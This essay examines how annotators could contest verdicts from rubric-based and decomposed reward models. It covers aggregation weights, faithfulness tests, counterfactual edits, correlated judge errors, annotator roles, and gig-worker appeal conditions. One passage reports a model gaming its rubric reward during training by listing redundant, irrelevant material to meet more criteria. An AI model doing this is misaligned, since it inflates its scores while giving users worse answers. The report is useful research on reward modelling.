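An LLM judge with a rubric can show a challenger more than these numerical designs because it can give a reason for each verdict. In Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source framework, the judge evaluates one criterion at a time and returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two citing evidence from the response. The framework adds up the weights of the criteria met, subtracts any penalties and divides by the total positive weight. A historian could find the "met" beside the accuracy criterion, read the reason and point to the error. Rao and Callison-Burch warn, however, that these reasons are after-the-fact rationalizations and can't replace human review.

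The score can still depend on a setting outside the rubric, such as how to treat criteria the judge cannot assess. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 1 and 1, and the judge marks the first as met, the second as unmet and the third as impossible to assess. The score is 3/4, or 0.75, if the developer has chosen to skip such criteria, and 3/5, or 0.60, if they count as zero. A challenger with the rubric and all three verdicts would also need to know the setting to work out the score.

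Some developers leave the aggregation to the judge as well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training a model on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. In the explicit version, the judge checked each criterion, and a formula combined the results using hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the implicit version, the judge received the whole rubric with its importance labels and gave one rating from 1 to 10.

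The implicit version performed best overall. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune, and leave the choice to practitioners. Developers may therefore have to choose between performance and openness, though the experiments used small models from before 2026 and the trade-off may have changed. Someone contesting an implicit judgment could see every criterion but not how much each one counted, so they would have only half of a decomposed explanation.

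### A worked example

An invented example with ProbeRM's five components shows how much the hidden half can matter. Two answers to the same prompt receive these scores:

| Component | Answer A | Answer B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Compliance | 2.5 | 4.5 | +2.0 |
| Clarity | 3.0 | 4.5 | +1.5 |
| Coverage | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Fidelity | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 3.60 | 3.90 | +0.30 |

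B wins. The last column is a reward difference explanation, and it shows which scores could change that result. A leads by a combined 2.0 points on accuracy, coverage and fidelity. B's lead on compliance only equals that, so B wins only because it also leads on clarity.

An annotator who preferred A could contest its compliance score. Suppose the judge marked A down for ignoring a word limit that the prompt never set. A reviewer can confirm this by reading the prompt. If the reviewer then raises A's compliance score to 4.5, A's mean becomes 4.00 and A wins. Any increase of more than 1.5 points would be enough.

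The annotator could instead accept all ten scores and contest the weights. With weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.2 for coverage and 0.1 for each of the others, A again wins, by 4.00 to 3.70. A smaller change would also be enough, as long as accuracy's weight exceeds about 38% and the other four components share the rest equally. The plain average gives accuracy 20%. Many people would weight accuracy well above 38% for a question about drug doses, but few would for a birthday poem.

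The aggregation rule has to be as open to challenge as the component scores, because the weights can decide which response wins, and an appeal limited to the scores would leave the annotator unable to contest them. Deciding how much accuracy should count still requires an argument about the purpose of the response, and changing the weights would affect many other comparisons.

### When the stated weights mislead

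Even a published rule may not show how much each component counts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score. For each criterion, they measured the gap between the average score of responses that met it and the average score of those that didn't. A criterion's actual influence is its stated weight multiplied by this gap. Suppose a judge typically gives 0.95 for good formatting and 0.05 for bad, but 0.6 for accurate answers and 0.4 for inaccurate ones. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.2, so with equal weights formatting counts four and a half times as much as accuracy.

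Gaps like these varied widely in practice. For one judge, a version of Mistral-7B, they averaged about 22 on the judge's raw scale, with a standard deviation of about 9. When Fan and colleagues used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gap, the share of response groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because rescaling a criterion with a small gap also magnifies its noise. A developer may therefore have a good reason to leave the gaps unequal, and a challenger would need to know how widely each score usually varies.

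The same problem could affect ProbeRM, despite its equal weights. When Wang, Wu and colleagues deliberately degraded responses, making them less accurate lowered the accuracy score far less than making them less clear lowered the clarity score, though the edits may not have been equally severe.

The number of criteria a rubric devotes to a quality also affects how much that quality counts. If a rubric has seven equally weighted criteria, six on content and one on conciseness, conciseness makes up only a seventh of the reward. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar imbalance in training data for chatbots. They grouped the criteria into five broader dimensions and tracked each one while training a small model. The total reward kept rising, but the score for communication style stalled and the score for conciseness fell steadily. The model had learned to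 meet more criteria by listing redundant and irrelevant material, which an end user would have noticed only as longer answers.

Xia and colleagues then compared responses with one another on each dimension separately and weighted all the dimensions equally. Average late-training performance on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 67.4 to 72.5. The total rubric reward grew about as fast as before, so someone who saw only the totals could not have told the two training runs apart.

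A breakdown also can't show a quality that the rubric leaves out. In Xia and colleagues' data, each prompt's rubric covered two to five dimensions. To fill the gaps, Xia and colleagues took an ordinary reward model's score, removed the part that the rubric's dimensions could predict, and added the remainder as an extra component. This combination generally produced better responses than either signal alone. But the extra component has no name, because it is whatever the named ones fail to capture, so someone whose answer lost because of it would again face a single score with no explanation.

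## Do the named components reflect what the reward model responds to?

A component score can enter the reward exactly as stated and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Anyone with ProbeRM's five scores can check the sum, but checking whether the clarity score depends on clarity is much harder. A challenger needs to know whether it does, because arguing about an answer's clarity makes little sense if the score depends on something else.

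Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what a model's output depended on. They usually check this with a counterfactual test, changing one feature of a response to see whether the score moves as the explanation predicts.

### One fault can lower all five scores

Wang and colleagues, who developed ProbeRM, ran this kind of test on the smaller of their two models. They had a language model make five damaged versions of each of 200 good responses, one less accurate, one less compliant and so on. Human reviewers corrected the edits so that each version was worse mainly in the intended way. The table shows how far ProbeRM's average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell for the damaged versions.

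| Damaged quality | Accuracy score | Compliance score | Clarity score | Coverage score | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Compliance | 0.332 | 0.633 | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | 0.929 | 0.673 | 0.578 |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | 0.174 |

In every row, the score for the damaged quality fell the most, and it fell for at least 87.5% of individual responses. Wang and colleagues therefore call the scores "causally faithful". The test does show that someone who knows what is wrong with a response can predict which score will fall furthest on average.

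A challenger has to reason in the other direction, from a low score to a fault, and the columns of the table suggest that this is much less reliable. The accuracy score fell by 0.630 when the edits damaged clarity, but by only 0.153 when they damaged accuracy. Damage to clarity also lowered the compliance, coverage and fidelity scores more than damage to the matching quality did. The clarity edits may have been more drastic, so the columns can't show how each score reacts to equally serious faults, but they do show that a low accuracy score is weak evidence of a factual error.

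Suppose an annotator prefers an answer that follows every instruction but is muddled, and ProbeRM marks it down by the amounts in the clarity row. Its compliance score drops by 0.858, almost as much as its clarity score, which drops by 0.929. The annotator disputes the compliance score, and a reviewer agrees and restores it. Because each component counts for a fifth of the overall score, this returns only 0.17 of the 0.73 points that the answer lost. If clarity was the only fault, the answer should have lost 0.19 points, but its accuracy, coverage and fidelity scores are still too low and nobody has challenged them.

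Some of this spillover may be reasonable, since a reader can't give full credit for coverage to an explanation they can't follow. Wang and colleagues also found that the components carry some separate information. For each component, they removed whatever the average of the other four could predict, both from ProbeRM's scores and from those of its two teacher models. What remained of ProbeRM's scores still correlated with what remained of the teachers' scores, at 0.59 to 0.79. This shows that ProbeRM learned distinctions its teachers made, but not that the teachers measured the named qualities correctly.

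### Halo effects

People who rate work on several qualities often let their general impression affect every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for this effect in 12 LLM judges that scored school essays on several criteria at once. Good essays tend to do well on every criterion, so a correlation between criteria doesn't prove a halo effect. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each judge's harshness and each criterion's difficulty, then measured how strongly the leftover errors correlated across criteria.

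When Sunkavalli compared the judges with human raters on the same two sets of English essays, the judges generally had a weaker halo. Their median was 0.19 on the first set and 0.37 on the second, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Only two judges exceeded the lower human figure, both on the second set, and none exceeded the higher one. The planned comparison had given the opposite result, with an average halo of 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for trained people, but the judges had scored Brazilian exam essays in Portuguese, while the people had scored English essays under a different rubric. Sunkavalli still treats the question as open, partly because the comparison on the same essays came after the result of the planned one was known.

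The halo can be reduced, which matters more to a challenger. In a follow-up test on six cheaper judges, Sunkavalli scored each criterion in a separate request, and the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A reviewer could therefore have an LLM judge rescore a disputed criterion separately. Reviewers can't do this with ProbeRM, because it computes all five scores from one internal representation.

Rescoring can introduce a new error if the judge has changed since the first scoring. The 12 judges' average scores for the same essays differed by as much as 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, though all correlated about equally well with the human scores. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points. A judge's harshness mostly cancels out when it scores both responses in a pair. But if a reviewer rescores only the disputed response with a newer version, the ranking could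 flip for reasons unrelated to the complaint.

### Overlapping criteria

Chen and colleagues warn that a longer, more detailed rubric can make the qualities harder to keep apart, because each added criterion creates more opportunities for criteria to interfere with one another. They also report that rewording a rubric changes judges' verdicts even when its meaning stays the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates whether a rubric's wording can hint at the verdict regardless of what the response contains.

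Overlap also makes the case against a response look stronger than it is. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, treat each criterion as a noisy vote on which of two responses is better. Under their assumptions, the chance that the weighted vote picks the wrong response is at most exp(−Q/2), where

Q = (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw).

Here w is the list of weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion's votes favour the right answer, and Σ measures how much the criteria's errors vary and coincide. A larger Q means a more trustworthy verdict.

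Suppose two equally weighted criteria each have a lean of 0.3 and an error variance of 1. If their errors are independent, Q is 0.36/2, or 0.18. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, Q is 0.36/3.8, or about 0.095, while one criterion alone gives 0.09. So when two criteria have errors this correlated, failing both is hardly more evidence against an answer than failing one, although a breakdown would show two low scores.

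Shen and colleagues tested rubrics on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark for LLM judges. GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with a rubric that a language model had written from the prompt alone. The researchers then had the rubric writer look at sample responses, split criteria that too many of them met, and drop criteria that were redundant or favoured a weaker model's answers. This raised accuracy to 70.0% with equal weights and 73.3% with weights adjusted for correlation, so most of the improvement came from better criteria. The adjusted weights are also harder for challengers to argue about than a plain average, because they come from a matrix calculation.

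### Testing a verdict by editing the responses

An ordinary reward model has no named components to examine, so researchers explain its judgments afterwards by editing responses and scoring them again. This requires only the ability to query the model, much like the tests that Huang and Grote would offer people contesting a decision.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in a response and rewrites around them, making the winning response worse or the losing one better. The researchers call an edit that reverses the ranking a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual, which they take as a sign that the attribute mattered less.

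In one example from Jiang and colleagues, two reward models both preferred a response that declined to reveal private information about a phone number. The first model reversed its preference after edits to the response's appropriateness, relevance, assertiveness, sensitivity and informativeness. Of the five attributes whose edits most lowered the second model's score, only sensitivity and informativeness reversed its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model responded to the privacy risk, while the first responded mostly to manner and helpfulness. An annotator who saw only the verdicts would have had no reason to question either model. In another example, the second model gave a refusal to help with betting on dog fights a higher score after an edit made the refusal disrespectful, which would be a good reason to challenge the model.

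The method doesn't always produce a counterfactual. In a dataset of short, helpful replies, it found at least one for each of the two responses in about 80% of comparisons, but in a dataset of replies averaging about 800 words, it did so in only 33%. It also can't reveal preferences about attributes that aren't on its list.

A more basic problem is that an edit can change more than it was supposed to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to begin with a consonant and change nothing else. A reward model gave one of the misspelled reviews −7.6 and its rewrite −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, so the 2-point difference could not be attributed to the opening letter alone. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with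 a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had made no difference.

The comparison that counts is therefore

effect of the feature = score of the version with it − score of the version without it,

where both versions have been through the rewriter. This cancels out the rewriter's side effects if they are the same in both directions and if they add to the score independently of the feature. Reber and colleagues average the result over many responses, which is cheap enough for routine use. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

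Reber and colleagues' results cast doubt on the common complaint that reward models favour long responses. Simple comparisons of long and short responses suggested a large bias towards length, but double rewriting produced much smaller estimates, and they suggest that the apparent bias may come mainly from the simple method. An annotator who suspects that padding decided a ranking could ask a language model to cut the padding, then ask it to put equivalent padding back, and compare the two rewritten versions.

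### RewardExplainer

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of attributes with language models trained to describe behaviours that might explain a reward model's preference. Each explainer receives a prompt, two responses and the reward model's preference between them. To check a description, a second language model adds the behaviour to the losing response and removes it from the winning one. The description passes if the first edit raises the reward model's score and the second lowers it. During training, the researchers rewarded the explainers for descriptions that passed. They then tested the explainers on 300 new pairs of responses for each of three reward models.

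| Source of the explanation | Passed both checks | Matched the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 19–23% | 72–74% |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 35–38% | 75–79% |
| RewardExplainer | 38–48% | 82–92% |

The comparison is a little unfair to contrastive explanations, because GPT-4o picked three of the 15 attributes for each pair, whereas the full method would test all of them. Even so, training on the results of the checks clearly helped, and He and colleagues then used the explanations to make the reward models less biased.

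Requiring both checks also gives some protection against the problem with the film reviews. If the rewriter tidies whatever it touches, the tidying will help a description pass the check where the rewriter adds the behaviour, but will make it harder to pass the check where the rewriter removes it.

Passing is still a low bar, because even a small change in the right direction counts. For the prompt "Why are waves always on land?", the explainer named the winning response's invitation to specify the type of wave. This component passed both checks, but it affected the scores too little to decide the ranking. Adding such an invitation to the losing response raised its score by 2.5 points, when it was 8.8 points behind, and removing the invitation from the winning response lowered its score by only 0.3.

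Another example would be far more useful to a challenger. The prompt was to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, and the correct answer is −1. One response worked through several steps and reached 24, while the other gave only the answer 4. The reward model scored the first 4.8 and the second 2.4. RewardExplainer attributed the preference to the step-by-step explanation, and removing the steps lowered the first response's score by 3.6 points, which reversed the ranking. A reviewer could reasonably ask why steps that led to a wrong answer raised the score so much.

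An edit can also change more than the component it is meant to test. A losing response to "Why can cattle fly?" was confused and at one point implied that cattle have wings. The explainer's reason for the preference was that the winning response answered the question directly before adding context. To test this, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the losing response, and its score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. That sentence made the response both more direct and more correct, so the test can't show which of the two mattered.

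### Why predicting the verdict does not show its cause

RewardExplainer's success at matching the winner is much weaker evidence than its results on the two checks, although it sounds more impressive. In the prediction test, a language model picks the response that better fits one description, and the description counts as correct if the reward model preferred that response. Since the explainer was given the winner in advance, it only had to name something that the winner did more of.

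If the winning response has accurate dates and neat headings and the losing one has neither, "uses headings" correctly predicts the winner, even if the reward model ignored the headings and responded only to the dates. An annotator who trusted this explanation might object that the model rewards decoration, but a reviewer who deleted the headings would find that the score hadn't changed.

This must happen often with RewardExplainer. For the version that did best on both measures, 92% of the descriptions matched the winner and 48% passed both checks, so at least 43% matched the winner but failed at least one check.

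Likewise, accurate rankings don't show that ProbeRM's component scores measure what they are named for, because the totals can still put responses in the right order when several components react to the same fault.

### When several judges make the same mistake

A reviewer who doubts a component score might ask a second judge. Whether this helps depends on how often the two judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two decision models with LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasons. The judges gave verdicts on single criteria for responses that people had labelled. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with the human labels.

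The researchers then picked out 84 wrong verdicts in which one decision model, Jev, had been most confident. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLM judges repeated nearly as many of the errors, and pooling several judges' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best judge alone.

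Suppose 30% of a judge's confident verdicts on some criterion are wrong, and a second judge agrees with 90% of the right ones. If the second judge repeated half of the wrong ones, its agreement would reduce the chance of an error from 30% to about 19%. If it repeats 96% of them, the chance is about 31%, so its agreement provides no reassurance.

Some of these verdicts may not be plain mistakes. On datasets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Either way, a challenger whose view matches the human label would probably lose if the only reviewer were another LLM judge.

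Human labels are also an imperfect check on individual components. In HelpSteer2, one of the datasets in the study, people's ratings of correctness correlate at 0.94 with their ratings of overall helpfulness. Incorrect answers are usually unhelpful, so this doesn't prove a halo effect, but it makes it hard to test with these labels whether a judge can tell the two qualities apart.

### Evidence for a review and evidence for a reversal

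A fairly rough test should be enough to meet a triggering standard. If adding a behaviour raises the losing response's score and removing it lowers the winner's, a reviewer has something specific to examine. This test takes only a few queries. A component score that contradicts the text should also be enough, such as a low compliance score for an answer that followed every instruction. An explanation that only predicts the winner should not be enough, because almost any real difference between the two responses could also predict it.

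An overturn standard requires evidence that the judgment was wrong by the developer's own criteria and that correcting it would change the winner. The simplest evidence comes from the response itself, such as a wrong date in an answer that received full marks for accuracy. Because one fault can affect several components, the reviewer should recheck all of them for both responses before recalculating the totals.

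To support a complaint that the reward model rewarded polish or padding, an edit to the polish or padding has to reverse the ranking without changing anything else of substance. If a language model made the edit, the comparison should be between two rewritten versions. Evidence that a reward model favours padding on average can justify a review of the model, but it can't show that padding decided a particular ranking, however many responses the evidence covers.

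## What can annotators challenge, and when should their view prevail?

A developer's criteria can settle a dispute over a wrong date, but they help less when they don't cover the case or when an annotator thinks they are wrong. How much the annotator's view should count in those cases depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three roles, each with different grounds for appeal.

### What annotators are for

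In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every response, so the right label is the one the designers would have given. Asking annotators which response best fits company policy puts them in this role.

Annotators can also provide evidence that the designers don't have. It may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive. Designers would be irrational to ignore such evidence just because they had expected something else. For facts, they should look for annotators with relevant expertise. For community standards, they need a representative group, or people unusually good at judging what the community thinks.

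The most demanding role is authority, where annotators have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions count because of who made them, not because they are likely to be correct. A lone annotator has no such right, but a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to respect their decisions. One of Coyne's examples is "jury learning", a 2022 method that models every annotator in a dataset and has the developer choose which groups should determine the result, and in what proportion.

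Developers rarely state which role they want annotators to play. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. An annotator could reasonably wonder whether to apply OpenAI's idea of harm, their own or the public's. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

### What an appeal could claim

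Coyne is concerned with how developers should design annotation, not with appeals, but the roles suggest what an annotator would have to argue.

| Role | Possible claim | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The reviewer or the model misapplied the guidelines | The guidelines, their worked examples, or an answer from the designers |
| Evidence about facts | The judgment got a fact wrong | A source, a calculation or relevant expertise |
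| Evidence about a community | The judgment missed what the community thinks | The views of more people from that community |
| Authority | The developer overrode a legitimate decision | Records of how the developer chose the group, how the group voted and what the developer did next |

An annotator in the extension role has the weakest position, because designers have the last word on what they want. But the designers often don't overrule the annotator themselves. A vendor's reviewer or a model may do it, and both are also only standing in for the designers. If the designers' guidelines say to prefer short answers and a reviewer marks an annotator down for choosing one, the annotator has the better claim to be following the designers. If the designers have since changed their minds, future labels should follow their new preference, but it would be unfair to count the old label as the annotator's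 mistake.

On questions of fact, the view with the best evidence should prevail, even if only one person holds it. Suppose three ordinary annotators think medical answer A is more accurate than answer B, and a pharmacist thinks the opposite. Each ordinary annotator is right 60% of the time on such questions and the pharmacist 90%, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely to be the more accurate one before anyone judged them. The odds in favour of B are then 9 to 1.5³, or about 2.7 to 1, so B has about a 73% chance of being more accurate despite losing the vote three to one. If the ordinary annotators were right 70% of the time, B's chance would fall to about 41%. When the answers differ on something a reviewer can look up, such as a dose, the reviewer should do that instead of weighing opinions.

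When a judgment depends on community standards, an annotator's own reaction counts as one response to a poll, however well they argue for it. Their appeal is stronger if they can show that the developer's sample left out people like them. Coyne also makes an exception to polling for questions about actual harm. Outsiders often can't anticipate how something will hurt a particular group, so a few members of that group may notice harm that a large representative sample misses.

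Under the authority model, someone who loses a fair vote can't claim that their side should have won, but they can object that the developer chose an unrepresentative group, removed members for disagreeing, or ignored the result. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and have a chance of winning some of them. So a group that loses every vote has a stronger complaint than one that loses once.

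Annotators could also argue that the developer judged them by the standards of the wrong role. Coyne calls it self-defeat when a company recruits people for their independent judgment and then drops them for disagreeing with its own labels. It is worse for a company to advertise its annotators as representative while keeping control of the outcome, which can make it look less responsible for any harm than it is. To prove this, an annotator would need to see which labels the company had overridden.

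### One role per component

Coyne's main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose a role for each. Every dimension would get its own annotators, instructions and method of combining labels. Changing only how labels are combined would not be enough, because many of the problems start when the developer selects and instructs the annotators.

Coyne recommends treating annotators' judgments as evidence about facts when they assess the accuracy of a medication dose, and as evidence about what the community thinks when they assess whether it is offensive to repeat words from popular songs. The designers can decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because it is their product, though annotators may know more about what customers like. A representative group should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuses to answer.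 Who won is a factual question, but Coyne argues that the choice to refuse needs democratic input.

This seems to fit decomposed reward models well. An appeal about ProbeRM's accuracy score could go to a fact-checker, for example, and one about tone to the designers. But ProbeRM puts tone in the same component as fidelity to the context, which is mostly a matter of fact. Helpfulness, a common component in other models, is broader still. Coyne cites research that divides it into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A component's name therefore doesn't always indicate who should hear the appeal.

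Another problem is that unclear writing also lowers ProbeRM's accuracy score. A decision about style, which is up to the designers, could therefore lower a score that experts are entitled to correct. An expert who restored the score would be correcting the effect of that decision.

ProbeRM's component labels also came from two language models, so annotators had no role in them. Coyne discusses a similar arrangement in Constitutional AI, where designers write principles and a language model applies them to responses. The designers' preferences enter through the principles, while the model's understanding of words like "harmful" comes from its training data. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. A member of that group could complain that the model had misapplied the principles, much as an annotator might complain that a reviewer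 had misread the designers' guidelines.

Coyne leaves open how much each dimension should count, but suggests also asking whether designers, evidence or a representative group should settle the weights. In the earlier example with five components, the winning answer changed once accuracy had enough weight. A medical expert could prove that one answer was more accurate and provide evidence about how much damage inaccurate answers do. But medical expertise doesn't entitle someone to decide how much clarity to give up for accuracy. That decision belongs to the designers or, if the stakes for the public are high enough, to people who represent the public.

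### When the reward model disagrees with the annotator

Reward models often disagree with the labels that developers train them on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 160,800 pairs of texts from a public Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, an earlier one trained only on other data and a later one trained on the Anthropic pairs as well.

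The earlier model scored the annotator's choice higher in 57% of pairs, and the later one in 74%. Revel and colleagues call the remaining 26% "alignment resistance". Their abstract links this figure to pairs where a language model also disagreed with the annotator, but their results give it as a share of all pairs. The additional training also made judgments worse in 8% of pairs, where the earlier model had agreed with the annotator and the later one did not.

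A reward model that matched every label would also copy the careless ones, so the 26% doesn't show whether the model or the annotator was right. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features, and used its marks for helpfulness and harmlessness to work out which text it favoured. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator in 86% of the pairs where both reward models had done so, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither had, so in most of those pairs it favoured the same text as the reward models.

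The evidence that the annotators were usually wrong in these cases is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 Turbo gave both texts the same marks for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates describe only the minority of pairs where it found a difference. Revel and colleagues also suggest that the two models may share an interpretation of these terms that differs from the annotators'. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeat one another's confident mistakes, so a second model's judgment shouldn't settle the disagreement.

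The study does give annotators some grounds for requesting a review. Revel and colleagues estimated how much each feature added to a text's score when the other features stayed the same. After training on the Anthropic pairs, the reward model scored harmless texts 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. But eloquence still added 0.81 points, down from 1.40. An annotator who had preferred a plain answer to an eloquent but less helpful one could cite this remaining effect of eloquence.

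Tone also affected the reward model's judgments. Revel and colleagues had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. The odds that it would switch to disagreeing with the annotator rose by about 13% when the annotator's choice became less positive, and by about 12% when the rejected text became more positive. These effects are small, and because the researchers had each text reworded only once, other changes in the wording may have contributed to them.

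### Noise or different standards

Disagreement in the Anthropic data was more common when the rejected text had good features, when the chosen text had bad ones, or when the two were hard to tell apart. Revel and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the labels are noisy or the pairs ambiguous. The disagreement could also come from annotators applying different standards, since Coyne reports that Anthropic's researchers mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. One annotator might prefer a full answer to a risky question and another a refusal, without either making a mistake. The dataset records one choice for each pair, so we can't tell from it whether a choice was a mistake or a minority view.

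A developer could test whether annotators disagree because of random slips or different standards by asking them to label some pairs twice, far enough apart that they don't remember their first answers. If they share a standard and disagree only through random slips, they should agree with their own earlier choices as often as they agree with one another. If everyone slipped 10% of the time, for example, both rates would be 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). If annotators repeated 82% of their own choices but agreed with one another on only 65%, they would be applying different standards. The developer would still need to find out whether they had different values or some had misunderstood the instructions.

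Developers can reasonably average out annotators' disagreement if the annotators are extending the designers' judgment or all trying to identify the same fact. But if the annotators' labels are evidence about a community, their disagreement is part of what the developer wanted to learn. Removing it can also make a model look better. The jury learning researchers quoted by Coyne found that a classifier for toxic comments performs worse once the test properly counts labels from minority groups.

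Some noise comes from the way companies organise the work. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. About two thirds of respondents had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of these said the estimates were often too short to do the work accurately. Only 13% said they never received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. A former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay-length response, grade it and write feedback.

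AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that Google used to encourage raters to pass specialised responses to someone with the right expertise, but in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This change matters if annotators are there to provide evidence. Labels produced in these conditions may not reflect annotators' considered opinions, and an appeal might be the first time anyone asks for them.

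### Contesting a rating in practice

Today, annotators who want to contest something mostly want to contest their own ratings and account decisions. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 86% of respondents said that the metrics for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Thirty-one percent had been suspended, and 88% of them were not paid during the suspension. These figures don't measure how common such problems are among annotators in general. The researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, and the respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who judge chatbot answers.

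One former Outlier worker told the researchers that the platform had suspended their account for violating its community guidelines. The worker emailed support and got what looked like an automated reply. Three months later, a manager the worker happened to know got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated flag had caused the suspension and that nobody had checked it. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, said that platforms withhold their reasons to avoid helping scammers, which leaves honest workers without an explanation.

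AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* includes a similar account from India. An Outlier worker compared pairs of AI answers for about three days and earned roughly $20–30. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged policy breach, and the worker says the company never gave a proper response or paid anything. Both accounts come only from the workers, but in neither case did the worker have enough information to mount the kind of challenge Huang and Grote describe.

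The closest thing to a documented label dispute comes from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's study. Another former Outlier worker, an expert in business, had a response marked down by a reviewer without that expertise and had to go through an appeal process. The worker said managers often avoided the effort of an appeal by advising people to do more good work and raise their average.

Following that advice may raise a worker's score, but it doesn't correct the mistaken rating. Suppose a worker has 19 tasks rated 5 and one wrongly rated 1, for an average of 4.8. Twenty more perfect tasks raise the average to 4.9, but if the developer uses ratings to choose its training data, it may still throw away the good response that was rated 1. If the developer hired the worker for their expertise, the worker's view should normally have prevailed over the reviewer's.

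No data-labelling platform appears to publish how many disputes like this it receives or how often workers win them. Conditions for appeals seem poor across the industry. Outsource Accelerator's *Oxford report highlights poor conditions for AI gig workers* summarises a study that scored 15 platforms, including Scale AI, on criteria such as management and contracts, and found that none maintained basic standards of fair work. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, GIZ, adds that non-disclosure agreements routinely stop data workers from reporting harms or seeking recourse. These agreements could be a particular obstacle in label disputes, where the evidence is the client's confidential prompts and responses.

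### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, the company that runs Outlier, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers through invasive biometric checks. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all five complaints object to tracking tools on workers' devices, repeated identity checks, and Scale AI's failure to answer requests for personal data.

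Automated decisions also come up, though they are not one of the three grievances. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that noyb wants regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. A ChatGPT-written summary that Hetzscholdt (2026) published in *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* says that workers had requested their data partly to find out whether automated decisions affected them.

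Rijo reports that Scale AI told The Register the allegations were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices to contributors and requires their consent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that regulators had not established any wrongdoing by 3 November.

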